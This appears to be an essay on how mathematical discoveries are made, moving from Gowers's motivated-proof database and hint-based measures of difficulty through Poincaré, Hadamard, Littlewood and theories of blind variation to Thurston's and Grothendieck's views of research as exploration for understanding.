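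Gowers suggests that using a known theorem is motivated if the solver has identified a feature the problem ought to have and exactly one known result would provide it. This is means-ends analysis with a library of theorems in place of a short list of steps. But he has trouble making the Baire example fit this rule. The new version of the problem doesn't look any simpler than the old one, and he can say only that "we somehow know from experience" that such a change is likely to help. Byrnes's solver has similarly learned which thoughts tend to be useful.

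He also concedes that it may be unrealistic to motivate every move before making it. He would count a move as justified if it is one of only a few options and leads, after one further step, to something very desirable, which amounts to looking about two steps ahead.

### A database of motivated proofs

In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers announced a plan in September 2025 to collect about 1,000 such proofs within two years. Contributors will build them on a website where they can't type in any mathematics. They can select expressions already on the screen, choose from short menus and accept suggestions that count as obvious. Anyone who needs an unusual object has to produce it through permitted moves, which include dropping an assumption or trying the simplest case. There was a working prototype by March 2026, which Gowers described as very preliminary in *Towards a database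 of motivated proofs* (2026).

Deciding what counts as obvious is hard. Gowers's rule of thumb is that a theorem is obvious in context if it is one of the first things ChatGPT suggests when someone describes the goal without giving too much away. When he said he wanted to show that a certain function takes the value 1 somewhere, ChatGPT's second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, the standard tool for this. He recognizes that the rule fails if a model makes a brilliant suggestion straight away, which will happen more often as models improve.

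Gowers's database will show how someone could have found each proof. He decided against simply asking mathematicians how they found their proofs because, he says, people can forget where an idea came from within seconds, much as they forget a dream, and what seems obvious to one person doesn't to another. This approach makes sense if the aim is to train AI, but it limits what the database can show about mathematicians, because a purposeful route to a theorem may exist even if the person who discovered it got there some other way.

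### Measuring difficulty in hints

Gowers and his group have also tried to define how difficult a proof is. He explains their idea in his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, where he sketches the hints that might have led an expert to an AI system's solution of a problem in geometry. The difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of its hint sequence, the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. He measures length in bits, so a hint that only tells the expert whether to look for a proof or a counterexample is one bit long. He imagines a "hint book" in which frequently useful hints have short codes.

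Length alone won't do, because an expert can replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests something like

2ᵏ + t

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once the hints are known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert would need 10,000 hours without hints, 200 hours with the right five bits and 20 hours with the right ten. To put everything in the same units, suppose also that trying one hint sequence takes an hour.

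| Bits of hints, k | 2ᵏ | Reconstruction time, t | 2ᵏ + t | 2ᵏ × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 200 | 232 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,044 | 20,480 |

The smallest value of 2ᵏ + t is 232, so five bits is the best compromise. Gowers admits that the formula ignores the time spent exploring the possible hint sequences. An expert who follows a wrong hint may not find out within an hour. If each wrong sequence takes as long as the right one, the total is closer to 2ᵏ × t, as in the last column. Five bits is still best, but searching for them now reduces the total time by only about a third.

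He also admits that a short hint can be very surprising. If an expert thinks there is only one chance in 16 that a conjecture is false, then "look for a counterexample" should count as four bits, since 2⁴ = 16, even though the hint book might encode it in one bit. The answer also depends on the expert, the expert's motivation and how much work still counts as an exercise.

A proof that needs 40 bits of hints would take about 10¹² guesses if the expert could check only complete hint sequences, but at most 80 if the expert could check each bit before guessing the next. Real problems fall in between. People can find proofs that need long hint sequences only if they can tell partway through that they are making progress, and most of Gowers's rules are attempts to say how they can tell.

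*Proof Perplexity* (2026) applies a related idea to single steps. It proposes removing a step from a proof and letting a program try to recover it within a fixed search budget. If w is the complexity of the step's original proof and w′ is the complexity of the proof the program finds, the step's score is 1 − w′/w, with a small positive minimum. A step of complexity 40 that the program recovers with a proof of complexity 4 scores 0.9, so it was probably routine. A score near the minimum suggests that the step contained an idea. But the score depends on the particular program used, and may not match how surprising a mathematician would find the step.

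### Planning depth in board games

Lookahead is much easier to measure in games than in mathematics. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. His 1946 study compared grandmasters with weaker but still expert players. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they didn't look much further ahead. Both groups looked at most about six or seven turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately, and considered a few dozen moves in total. Many psychologists concluded that the best players mainly recognize good moves, and calculate no more deeply than other strong players.

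Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, came to a different conclusion. Chess is too complex for precise estimates of planning depth, and most laboratory tasks are too simple for anyone to plan deeply, so they used an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Each square can be empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶ arrangements, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. In an earlier version of the study, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) explain that they also wanted a game that was new to the players, so that they could watch the players learn.

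They then built a computer model of a player. The model scores a position by features such as how many pieces are already in a row, and keeps extending whichever line of play looks most promising, a method called best-first search. The researchers adjusted the model until its moves matched those of real players. According to the summary of a talk at the University of Oxford, *Human planning in large state spaces*, the model also predicted where people looked, how long they took and what they did in positions they hadn't seen before. The researchers then used the fitted models to estimate how far ahead people planned, and found that better players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app.

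*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, presents it as evidence in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. The two abilities depend on each other. Recognizing good moves makes it possible to look further ahead, as a rough calculation shows. With 30 empty squares, there are 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 = 657,720 ways to play the next four pieces. A player who sees at a glance which three moves are worth considering each time has only 81 to check.

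The two studies may not conflict, because de Groot's players were all strong, while van Opheusden and colleagues included people who were still learning. Depth could increase early and then level off. That would fit Shah's expectation that planning develops gradually, though only for games. The depth estimates also depend on the model, since nobody observed the players' imagined moves directly.

### Moves that have to be invented

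Someone playing four in a row has at most 36 moves to choose from, but a mathematician can introduce any object, and the right one may be something nobody has thought of before. If research depends on such inventions, then the game studies and the calculations about ten choices per step both leave out the hardest part.

Gowers replies that people build new objects out of small, familiar moves. The radius δ was a very simple case. A better example is the standard proof that there are arbitrarily long runs of whole numbers with no primes among them. In textbooks, the proof starts with the numbers n! + 2, n! + 3, …, n! + n, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The choice of n! seems to come from nowhere, but suppose the solver starts with an unknown x and wants none of the numbers x + 2, x + 3, …, x + n to be prime. It would be enough for x + 2 to be divisible by 2, x +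 3 by 3, and so on, which happens if x is divisible by every number from 2 to n. The product of those numbers is an obvious choice, and it equals n!.

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) describes how the same method can produce more complicated objects. The solver specifies almost nothing about the object and starts trying to prove that it works. When the attempt shows that the object needs a certain property, the solver looks for a family of objects with that property, then searches within that family in the same way. Someone who wants a counterexample can also start by trying to prove that there isn't one, because the attempt may reveal a simpler statement that the counterexample would have to violate. Both methods resemble the way Yudkowsky thinks scientists invent their tools, in that the goal determines what the new thing must be like.

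This answer works well when the goal puts clear requirements on the missing object. It is less convincing for some of the ideas mathematicians most admire. Gowers's example is the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of high-dimensional grid without any three in a line. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt solved it with polynomials, which don't appear in the problem. They took the idea from an earlier paper by Croot, Lev and Pach, where it simply appears in the statement of the first lemma. Gowers lists this as the sort of step that might deserve a prize for anyone who could explain how someone would think of it.

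His programme also starts from a statement that someone wants to prove. It explains much less about inventions like Thurston's way of thinking about geometric objects, which changed what mathematicians could ask. To go beyond single steps, Gowers suggests that a solver who can't find a useful move can describe the problem more abstractly and search for a general strategy instead. Fewer options fit an abstract description, so the search gets smaller, but the solver still has to choose a good abstraction.

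On the day Gowers announced his project, Zhangir Azerbayev raised a different objection in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022). He doubted that anyone could write down the rules people use to find proofs. Programmers had failed to write adequate rules for vision, speech and the board game Go, and had succeeded only when they let computers learn. If the rules for finding proofs were simple enough to state, he argued, mathematics teachers would have discovered many of them by now, and books like Pólya's would have led to steadily more detailed ones. Instead, students learn to prove theorems by doing many exercises.

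Azerbayev was right about the best way to build a machine. In September 2025 Gowers still expected language models trained in the usual way to struggle with research problems. In May 2026 he reported, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, that a model had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. That removes one reason for thinking that human mathematicians must have rules, though it doesn't show that they lack them. If Azerbayev is also right about people, mathematicians may still be searching toward a goal, but using a trained judgement about what to try next that they can't fully explain.

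## Research as unconscious combination and selection

Azerbayev's idea that mathematicians rely on a trained judgement they can't explain has a famous precedent. In 1908 Henri Poincaré, the leading French mathematician of his time, told a society of psychologists in Paris how he had made his first great discovery almost thirty years earlier. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the essay that came out of the lecture, he says that to invent is to choose. Anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, he argues, but nearly all the combinations are useless, and a lifetime would be too short to look through them all. He compares the inventor to a second examiner, who questions only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination. He thought this earlier examination was mostly unconscious.

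Poincaré didn't think he was good at looking ahead. He said he would make a poor chess player because he would notice that a move was dangerous, consider several others, then forget the danger and play the first one. In mathematics, he relied on a feeling for the order of the whole argument to see where each part belonged.

### What Poincaré discovered

The sine function repeats: it has the same value at x and at x + 2π. Elliptic functions, which mathematicians already knew well, repeat in two directions. If identical parallelograms of the right shape cover the plane, an elliptic function takes the same values at matching points of all of them. Poincaré's new functions also repeat from tile to tile, but their tiles fill a disc and seem to shrink toward its edge. The transformations that carry one tile to another have the form

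z → (az + b)/(cz + d)

where z is a complex number standing for a point, and a, b, c and d are fixed numbers.

In hyperbolic geometry, tiles that seem to shrink can all be the same size. This geometry is non-Euclidean because many lines through a given point never meet a given line, where Euclid allows only one. It can be pictured as all the points above a horizontal line, with the length of a very short segment defined as its ordinary length divided by its height above the line. Doubling the size of the picture around a point on the horizontal line doubles both ordinary lengths and heights, so hyperbolic lengths stay the same. In this geometry the enlargement is a rigid movement, like sliding a sheet of paper across a table.

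Poincaré named the new functions "Fuchsian" after Lazarus Fuchs. According to *On the early history of moduli and Teichmüller spaces* (2016), he was grateful for the ideas he got from Fuchs's papers, although he had found problems in them. Nabonnand (2016), in *Henri Poincaré and his "model" of hyperbolic geometry*, describes the analogy that Poincaré came to see as central: Fuchsian functions are to tilings of the hyperbolic plane what elliptic functions are to tilings of the ordinary plane.

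### How he discovered it

Poincaré began by working deliberately toward a goal. He spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions could exist, which was false. He sat at his table for an hour or two each day and tried a great many combinations, but got nowhere.

One evening he drank black coffee, which he didn't usually do, and couldn't sleep. Ideas crowded in, and he felt them collide until two of them locked together. By morning he had established that one class of the functions did exist, those that come from the hypergeometric series, a well-known infinite sum. He was awake but wasn't directing the process, and he thought he had been watching his own unconscious work.

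The next step was fully deliberate. Elliptic functions can be written as one series divided by another, and Poincaré wanted to do the same for the new functions. He asked what properties the two series must have if they existed. The quotient has to stay the same from tile to tile, so it is enough if both series change by the same factor, which cancels. He found such series without difficulty. Pólya later recommended working backward in much the same way.

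Poincaré then left Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. At Coutances, as he put his foot on the step of an omnibus, it struck him that the transformations he had used to define his functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He could find nothing in his earlier thoughts that had led to the idea. He felt certain of it, carried on with a conversation, and checked it when he got home.

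He turned to some questions in arithmetic, made little progress, and went to the seaside in disgust. They concerned expressions such as x² + y² − z², and the whole-number substitutions that leave them unchanged. One of these replaces x, y and z by

x − 2y + 2z, 2x − y + 2z and 2x − 2y + 3z.

Poincaré was studying substitutions that leave expressions such as x² + y² − z² unchanged. One of them turns 3, 4, 5 into 5, 12, 13, and the expression equals zero for both. He hadn't suspected any connection with his earlier work on Fuchsian functions. Walking on a cliff one morning, he suddenly saw that these substitutions were transformations of non-Euclidean geometry, like the ones he had used to define the functions.

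Back in Caen, Poincaré found that the substitutions gave him new tilings and that his series method applied to those as well, so there were many more Fuchsian functions than he had found. He set out to construct them all, and describes the work as a siege in which he captured one outlying position after another until only one held out. At first his efforts to take it only helped him understand the difficulty, and he says that all this work was conscious.

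Military service at Mont-Valérien interrupted Poincaré's work. One day, as he was crossing the street, the solution to the remaining difficulty suddenly came to him. He waited until his service was over and then wrote the final memoir straight through.

Poincaré's idea at Coutances can be roughly dated from the paper on differential equations that he entered for a French Academy of Sciences prize. *Autour de pratiques algébriques de Poincaré* (2012) lists three supplements that he sent in 1880, on 28 June, 6 September and 20 December. Nabonnand finds the link with hyperbolic geometry already in the first, so the idea had presumably come by late June.

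| Episode | Was he working on it? | How the result related to his aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnight at his table | Yes | No result |
| Sleepless night | Awake, but not directing his thoughts | The opposite of what he had tried to prove |
| Search for the two series | Yes | What he was looking for |
| Omnibus at Coutances | No | A connection he wasn't looking for |
| Walk on the cliff | No | Another connection he wasn't looking for |
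| Siege | Yes | Much of what he wanted, but not the last part |
| Street at Mont-Valérien | No | The missing part |

Poincaré's sudden idea at Mont-Valérien answered a question he had worked on for some time, so the goal could still have been guiding his thoughts. But his ideas at Coutances and on the cliff answered questions he hadn't asked. They also changed his plans, since he began his systematic work only because the idea on the cliff had shown him how much there was to find.

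### Ideas set in motion

Poincaré preferred to think that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations blindly, and that only the few that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. He also considered that it might have good judgement and form only promising combinations, but he was reluctant to believe this. It would mean that the unconscious mind is better at mathematics than the conscious mind, since it succeeds where the conscious mind has failed.

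But no mind could form every possible combination, and a small random sample would probably miss the good one. Poincaré answers that conscious work beforehand limits the possibilities. He pictures ideas as atoms hooked to a wall. Working on a problem unhooks some of them, and they keep moving after the work stops, hitting one another and sometimes atoms still on the wall. He says the mathematician unhooked them in pursuit of "a perfectly determined aim", not at random.

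A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose a mathematician knows 1,000 ideas and must join the right two to make a discovery. There are 499,500 possible pairs. If the conscious work has set 20 ideas in motion, and every new pair has to include at least one of them, only 19,790 pairs remain, about 4% of the total. The right pair is likely to be among them only if the mathematician chose the 20 ideas with the problem in mind.

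In Poincaré's account, a goal enters during preparation, by affecting which ideas are available. It doesn't determine which of those ideas combine or, as he describes the filter, which combinations get through. This also explains how a fortnight spent on a false theorem could be useful, since trying to prove that certain functions can't exist brings to mind much the same ideas as trying to construct them.

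Poincaré adds that unconscious work never produces the result of a long calculation. It provides a starting point, and the calculating has to be done afterwards, with discipline and attention. If he is right, the unconscious mind can't follow a chain of steps to see where it leads, which counts against Yudkowsky's reply that people may be planning without knowing it.

### Hadamard's four stages

Jacques Hadamard, a younger French mathematician, made Poincaré's lecture the starting point of a book. Hadamard (1945), in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, divides discovery into four stages, taking some of the terms from the psychologist Graham Wallas:

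- preparation, which is deliberate work on the problem, often with nothing to show for it;
- incubation, a period away from the problem;
- illumination, the sudden arrival of an idea;
- verification, in which the mathematician checks the idea, states it precisely and prepares to use it.

Hadamard argues that unconscious work must fill the second stage. He rejects some writers' view that discoveries come from pure chance, because chance is the same for everyone and so can't explain why Charles Nicolle found out how typhus spreads and none of his nurses did, or why Poincaré had one brilliant idea after another.

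Others thought that a break simply rests the mind, but Hadamard cites people whose ideas came when they were tired. Another theory was that a thinker gets stuck in a wrong approach and needs time to forget it. Hadamard accepts that this can happen when someone returns to a problem after several months. But he thinks that someone who had rested or forgotten the wrong approach would still have to do new work, and Poincaré had no time to do any as he stepped onto the omnibus. His idea also wasn't so simple that it needed no work, since he had to verify it later.

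His own best example is a solution that came to him at the instant a noise woke him. It lay in a very different direction from everything he had tried, and he concluded that his earlier conscious work couldn't have produced it. But he could also have taken a new direction because he had forgotten the old ones. Nor does the suddenness show that he had worked on the problem unconsciously for days, since experts can recognize something in a moment without such work, as strong chess players do when they see a good move. Experiments on incubation are a better way to decide between these explanations.

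Hadamard also objects that if rest or forgetting were the whole explanation, preparation would be useless or even harmful. This doesn't follow, because someone can forget a bad approach and still remember what they learned about the problem while trying it.

He is more convincing about how closely a mathematician should aim. He compares preparation to firing a shotgun. If the shot scatters too widely, there is no point in aiming, but if it scatters too little, the hunter is likely to miss by an inch. Most of the failures he describes from his own career came from aiming too narrowly. While concentrating on a proof of Picard's theorem, he found a formula and put it aside until he could draw something significant from it. The formula led almost immediately to one of the main results he reached four years later by a much more complicated route, but he didn't notice this until another mathematician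 published the formula. His thesis also contained the ideas for two important theorems that he never saw. A planner who judges every thought by whether it helps with the present goal would make the same kind of mistake.

Hadamard still gives conscious aims a large role. He calls a result that is precise enough to build on a "relay-result", and he thinks the mathematician must then decide consciously where to go next. He also accepts that some discoveries need no illumination. He describes Newton's work on gravity as a continuous line of thought "constantly directed toward its goal", although Newton first had to recognize that the subject deserved so much attention.

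### Littlewood on the mountain

The Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood used the same four stages in an essay on working habits, reprinted in *Littlewood's Miscellany*. In the preparation stage, he says, the mathematician consciously strips the problem to its essentials, surveys what is known and considers analogies. If the mathematician wants the answer badly enough, the drive somehow passes to the subconscious, which in Littlewood's view "does all the real work". The goal therefore influences the unconscious work more than it does in Poincaré's account, where a sense of beauty selects the ideas. Littlewood admits that he can't explain what makes an idea emerge at the right moment.

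J. E. Littlewood once struggled for two months to prove a result he was fairly sure was true. While he was walking up a Swiss mountain, fully occupied by the climb, a device occurred to him that was so odd that, although it worked, he couldn't grasp the resulting proof as a whole.

Another idea came when he wasn't looking for anything in particular. He had been lecturing on certain differential equations and switched to those of astronomy for a change. On a walk after the lecture, he saw within seconds why a system of stars and planets can never permanently capture a new body, apart from infinitely rare exceptions. The argument considers all the states in which every body stays inside a fixed sphere for the whole future. One unit of time later, each has become another such state, so the collection moves into itself. A known theorem shows that its volume doesn't change, so it must still fill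 the same region. Every state in it therefore came from another state in it, and so on back through the infinite past, which means that any body that will always stay inside the sphere has always been there.

Littlewood says the argument, as it first came to him, contained three "lies" that any competent analyst could correct. He thought people always think this way when they come up with something new. His example supports Poincaré's claim that illumination provides a starting point, with the details to be worked out later. It also shows that the starting point can contain the structure of a whole proof, not just two ideas joined together.

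### Asking other mathematicians

Two researchers have asked living mathematicians versions of the old questions. Sriraman (2004), in *The Characteristics of Mathematical Creativity*, interviewed five at a large university in the American Midwest, four of whom had more than 30 years in the profession. Three described experiences that fitted the four stages. The fourth credited persistence and divine inspiration, and the fifth credited chance. Sriraman concluded that the model still applies, but he had designed the interviews partly to test it, and three out of five is modest support.

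One of the mathematicians interviewed, when stuck for an example, would switch to a different problem because working on it produced ideas for the first. In that case, the useful thinking during incubation is conscious but has a different goal. Many of the five also used heuristics like Pólya's during preparation, such as trying to prove a statement one day and disprove it the next. Sriraman points out that the four stages mainly describe work on a problem that someone has already posed and leave out how the problem arose.

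For *Mathematical Discovery*, Liljedahl (2004) emailed five of the questions from Hadamard's book to 150 eminent mathematicians, chosen from lists of prizewinners and members of a learned society. Twenty-five replied, and those with a good story may have been more likely to reply. One question was whether their main discoveries had come from deliberate effort in a definite direction or had arisen spontaneously, but Liljedahl doesn't report how many gave each answer. He grouped their comments into 12 themes, seven of them about the preparation stage. Many said that they learned more from talking than from reading, and that they understood other people's work by ignoring the details or by recreating it for themselves.

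Chance mattered a great deal to these mathematicians. Liljedahl distinguishes two kinds. Intrinsic chance is the luck of having the right ideas come together in one's head, as Poincaré described. Extrinsic chance is the luck of reading a particular article or meeting a particular person. A mathematician he calls Mark rarely felt any illumination except through chance. Sometimes a chance encounter had introduced him to a tool that let him return to a problem he had been forced to abandon. Mark didn't plan the encounter, but he could use the tool because he still wanted to solve the problem. A planner who keeps a list of unsolved problems and watches for anything that might help would behave the same way.

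### How blind is the variation?

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a general theory of creative thought, blind variation and selective retention, that owed a good deal to Poincaré. In this theory, a person produces many ideas without knowing which will work, tests them and keeps the ones that do. Simonton (2022), the theory's most active defender, recounts its history in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*. He admits that he made it harder to defend by calling it Darwinian and treating "blind" as if it meant "random", neither of which Campbell had done. Someone who tries ten keys from left to right is choosing blindly if any of them could be the right one, but isn't choosing at random.

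The two sides argued for half a century. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that this was because neither had properly defined creativity or blindness. His definitions use three numbers between 0 and 1 for each idea: p is the probability that the person thinks of it at the start, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. The idea's creativity c and its "sightedness" s, the opposite of blindness, are

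c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

s = p · u · v

Poincaré's search for two series was fairly sighted, because elliptic functions suggested it and gave him reason to expect success. With invented values of p = 0.8, u = 1 and v = 0.8, the search has a sightedness of 0.64 and a creativity of 0.04. If he had no expectation of the idea that came to him at Coutances, then p = 0, u = 1 and v = 0, so that idea has a sightedness of 0 and a creativity of 1.

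On these definitions, highly creative ideas have to be blind, because c is close to 0 whenever v is close to 1. No experiment could show otherwise, and a mathematician who had good reason to expect a new method to work can't get much credit for creativity. The psychologist Liane Gabora makes a related objection in *Probing the Mind Behind the (Literal and Figurative) Lightbulb* (2014). If "blindness" means only that people don't have solid knowledge beforehand of whether an idea will be useful, she knows of no theory of creativity that conflicts with this. In *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity* (2014), she also questions whether "variation" and "selection" are suitable terms.

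An earlier version of the theory was easier to test. Simonton had predicted that people who produce more work also produce more successes, but that the proportion of successes stays the same. Several studies challenged this, and he now thinks it was a mistake to extend the theory from single thoughts to finished works.

Defenders have another answer to the objection that experts don't guess blindly. *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that people usually have some idea of what will work, but traces that knowledge back to earlier trial and error. Yudkowsky uses a similar argument for the opposite purpose, counting a cat's trained reactions as consequentialist because of how they were formed. Both arguments are about where a person's judgement came from, and leave open how the person uses it to choose the next step.

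Still, v is useful for the comparison with planning because it measures how well a person can predict an idea's value. When v is zero, nobody can choose the idea for its consequences. But a search can have a clear purpose even when each trial is blind, as when someone tries one key after another to open a door. Simonton gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tested filament after filament for the light bulb against a list of requirements. Edison's goal determined those requirements, and the remaining question is whether the unconscious filter that Poincaré describes also selects ideas according to a goal.

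### Beauty or expected outcome

Poincaré's filter selects combinations for the beauty they already have, whereas a planner scores an option by predicting what it will lead to. A beautiful combination, he says, has parts so well arranged that the mind can take in the whole without effort while still seeing the details. He argues that this harmony lets us foresee a mathematical law, so the most beautiful combinations are also the useful ones, and beauty works as a heuristic for usefulness.

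He offers his mistakes as evidence. When a sudden idea turned out to be false, he almost always noticed that it would have been elegant if true. That suggests a filter that selects for elegance. But a filter that selected for solutions to his problem would also make mistakes, by letting through false ideas that would have solved the problem if true. To tell the two filters apart, he would have needed to look for false ideas that, if true, would have been elegant but no use to him, or useful but ugly.

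The true ideas provide some evidence about Poincaré's theory. At Coutances, Poincaré became aware of a beautiful connection he wasn't looking for, as his theory predicts. Littlewood's experience on the mountain is harder to explain with the theory. He couldn't take in the proof as a whole, so by Poincaré's standard it wasn't beautiful, but it was exactly what he had wanted for two months.

In *Poincare's Unconscious Processes*, a section of *The Emotion Machine* (2005), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggests how a goal could influence the filter. He proposes that during preparation people select mental "critics" that can detect progress on their particular problem, and keep these active during incubation. This would explain Littlewood's odd device and the solution at Mont-Valérien, but it would explain the insight at Coutances only if a sense of beauty, or some more general interest, also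 guided the selection.

The two kinds of filter should respond differently if the goal loses its value, as the food does in the experiments with rats. A mathematician might hear, while away from a problem, that someone else has solved it. Ideas useful only for that problem should then soon stop coming if the filter depends on the goal, but the elegant ones should keep coming if it depends on beauty.

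On Byrnes's account of reinforcement learning on thoughts, a mathematician's sense of beauty may partly result from years of finding out what works, so it can depend on outcomes without the mathematician predicting them at the time. Hadamard reports something like this when he says he caught errors his students might have missed because his calculations sometimes just didn't look right. A sense of beauty trained this way would favour the kinds of combination that had succeeded before, so it should be least reliable when a discovery is unlike anything the mathematician has seen.

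## Research as exploration for understanding

Poincaré and Littlewood had particular questions to answer, even if some of their best ideas answered other ones. Michael Atiyah, a leading British geometer, said he hardly ever began with a question or knew in advance where he was going. In a 1984 interview quoted in Gowers's *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, he objected to being asked how he selected a problem, because he didn't think he selected one. He said he moved around "in the mathematical waters", talked to people and followed up whatever emerged.

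This is closer to how the player with the square tiles works than to how the solver who looks ahead does. Other mathematicians share Atiyah's view that research is mainly an attempt to understand mathematics, and that theorems result from that attempt.

### Thurston's starting question

William Thurston, whose ideas about three-dimensional spaces prepared the way for Perelman, made the fullest case for this view in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1993). He was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted to give speculation and proof separate, recognized roles. Thurston preferred to begin by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, though he admitted that this was a leading question. He thought it would be a mistake to begin by asking how they prove theorems, because that would assume that there is a uniform, settled practice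 of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems.

Thurston's evidence is how people react to computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thinks their proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about whether the proof was right had little to do with it. Similarly, people new to computers may print the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list. Both examples show more about what people want from a result than about how they find one.

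Thurston then describes what he calls the popular model, in which mathematicians start from axioms, take some important questions and look for a chain of deductions that settles them. This process is close to the search that Newell and Simon programmed. Thurston objects that the model doesn't explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn add speculation to the model, but Thurston thinks they still treat theorems as the product.

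### Several ways of understanding one thing

Thurston next asks how people understand mathematics, and takes the derivative as his example. It can be the slope of a curve, the speed of something moving, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what a graph looks like under an ever stronger microscope. It can also be a set of rules for symbols, such as the rule that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹. He lists seven ways of thinking about it, then skips to a 37th that only specialists could follow, and sees no reason for the list to end. The differences tend to disappear once someone writes the ideas down as formal definitions.

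He thinks people have several mental faculties that work together only loosely, and that mathematics draws on at least six:

- language, which includes the language of symbols;
- vision, spatial sense and the sense of movement, which seem to work better when people imagine structures large enough to move around in;
- logic and deduction, though mathematicians seldom use the formal rules while thinking;
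- intuition, association and metaphor;
- stimulus and response, as when Thurston sees a diagram of a knot and writes down an algebraic description of it, much as a schoolchild sets out a long multiplication;
- a sense of process and time, which helps people remember a proof as a series of events.

Thurston says he puts a lot of effort into "listening" to his intuitions and associations, and that words, logic and detailed pictures can get in the way. This sounds more like Byrnes's picture of a thinker who follows thoughts that feel promising than like working backward from a goal. Thurston's knot diagrams also show that a research mathematician takes some steps out of habit. However, his list of mental faculties is rough and drawn from his own experience, and what feels like listening could still be guided by a goal.

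### Foliations and geometrization

Thurston ends his essay with two episodes from his career. The first concerns foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He began to study them as a graduate student and quickly proved some dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Soon he was proving results faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. He didn't think the subject was exhausted, because many approachable questions remained.

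He gives two reasons for what happened. His papers recorded his conclusions in a formidable technical style and didn't explain the background, so newcomers found it hard to learn how he thought. The second reason is that other mathematicians wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed credit for theorems of their own, while he had supposed they wanted answers.

In the second episode, Thurston spent years studying certain three-dimensional spaces with hyperbolic geometry, the geometry that Poincaré recognized at Coutances. He built an intuition for them and a stock of examples, constructions and proofs. Only then did he conjecture that all three-dimensional spaces of a very general kind have a certain geometric structure. This became known as the geometrization conjecture. Two or three years later, after a great deal of work, he proved it for a large class of these spaces, the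 Haken manifolds.

This time he concentrated on teaching people how to think about the subject. He sent out notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. He wrote papers on the substance of the proof but was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove, which left some for others, and the subject flourished. He predicted that nobody would prove the full conjecture by extending his own argument, and Perelman's proof did rely on Hamilton's very different methods.

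Two fields are too few to show that they fared differently because Thurston changed his behaviour, and mathematicians may have left foliations for other reasons. The order of events in the second episode is more useful for comparing research with planning. For years Thurston had no theorem to aim at, but once he had one, he worked toward it as single-mindedly as any problem solver. His clearest planning came later still, when he changed his approach because he had seen what one way of publishing led to and wanted a different outcome.

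### The rising sea

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, compared a theorem to a nut. One way to open it is to strike the shell with a chisel in different places until it cracks. Grothendieck preferred to soak the nut for weeks or months, until he could press the shell open by hand. *The Rising Sea* (McLarty, 2003) translates this passage and another in which a sea advances so quietly that nothing seems to happen until it has surrounded the hard ground. The sea represents a general theory that goes well beyond the theorem and eventually dissolves it.

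A much smaller result shows how this differs from attacking a problem directly. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is 4² + 7². In general, if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs. The direct one multiplies everything out and rearranges it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

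Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this, but may still wonder why it works.

The second proof begins by introducing new numbers, the Gaussian integers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. A short calculation shows that multiplying two Gaussian integers also multiplies their norms, and the theorem follows immediately. For example, 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i, so 65 is the norm of their product, 4 + 7i.

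The theory also gives results beyond the original theorem. Replacing 3 + 2i by 3 − 2i leaves the norm unchanged but makes the product 8 − i, so 65 is also 8² + 1². Replacing i by a square root of −2 gives a similar theorem about numbers of the form a² + 2b². Both 3 and 11 have this form, and so does their product, 33, which is 1² + 2 × 4². A solver who wanted only the original theorem would have little reason to invent a number system, because the direct proof is shorter.

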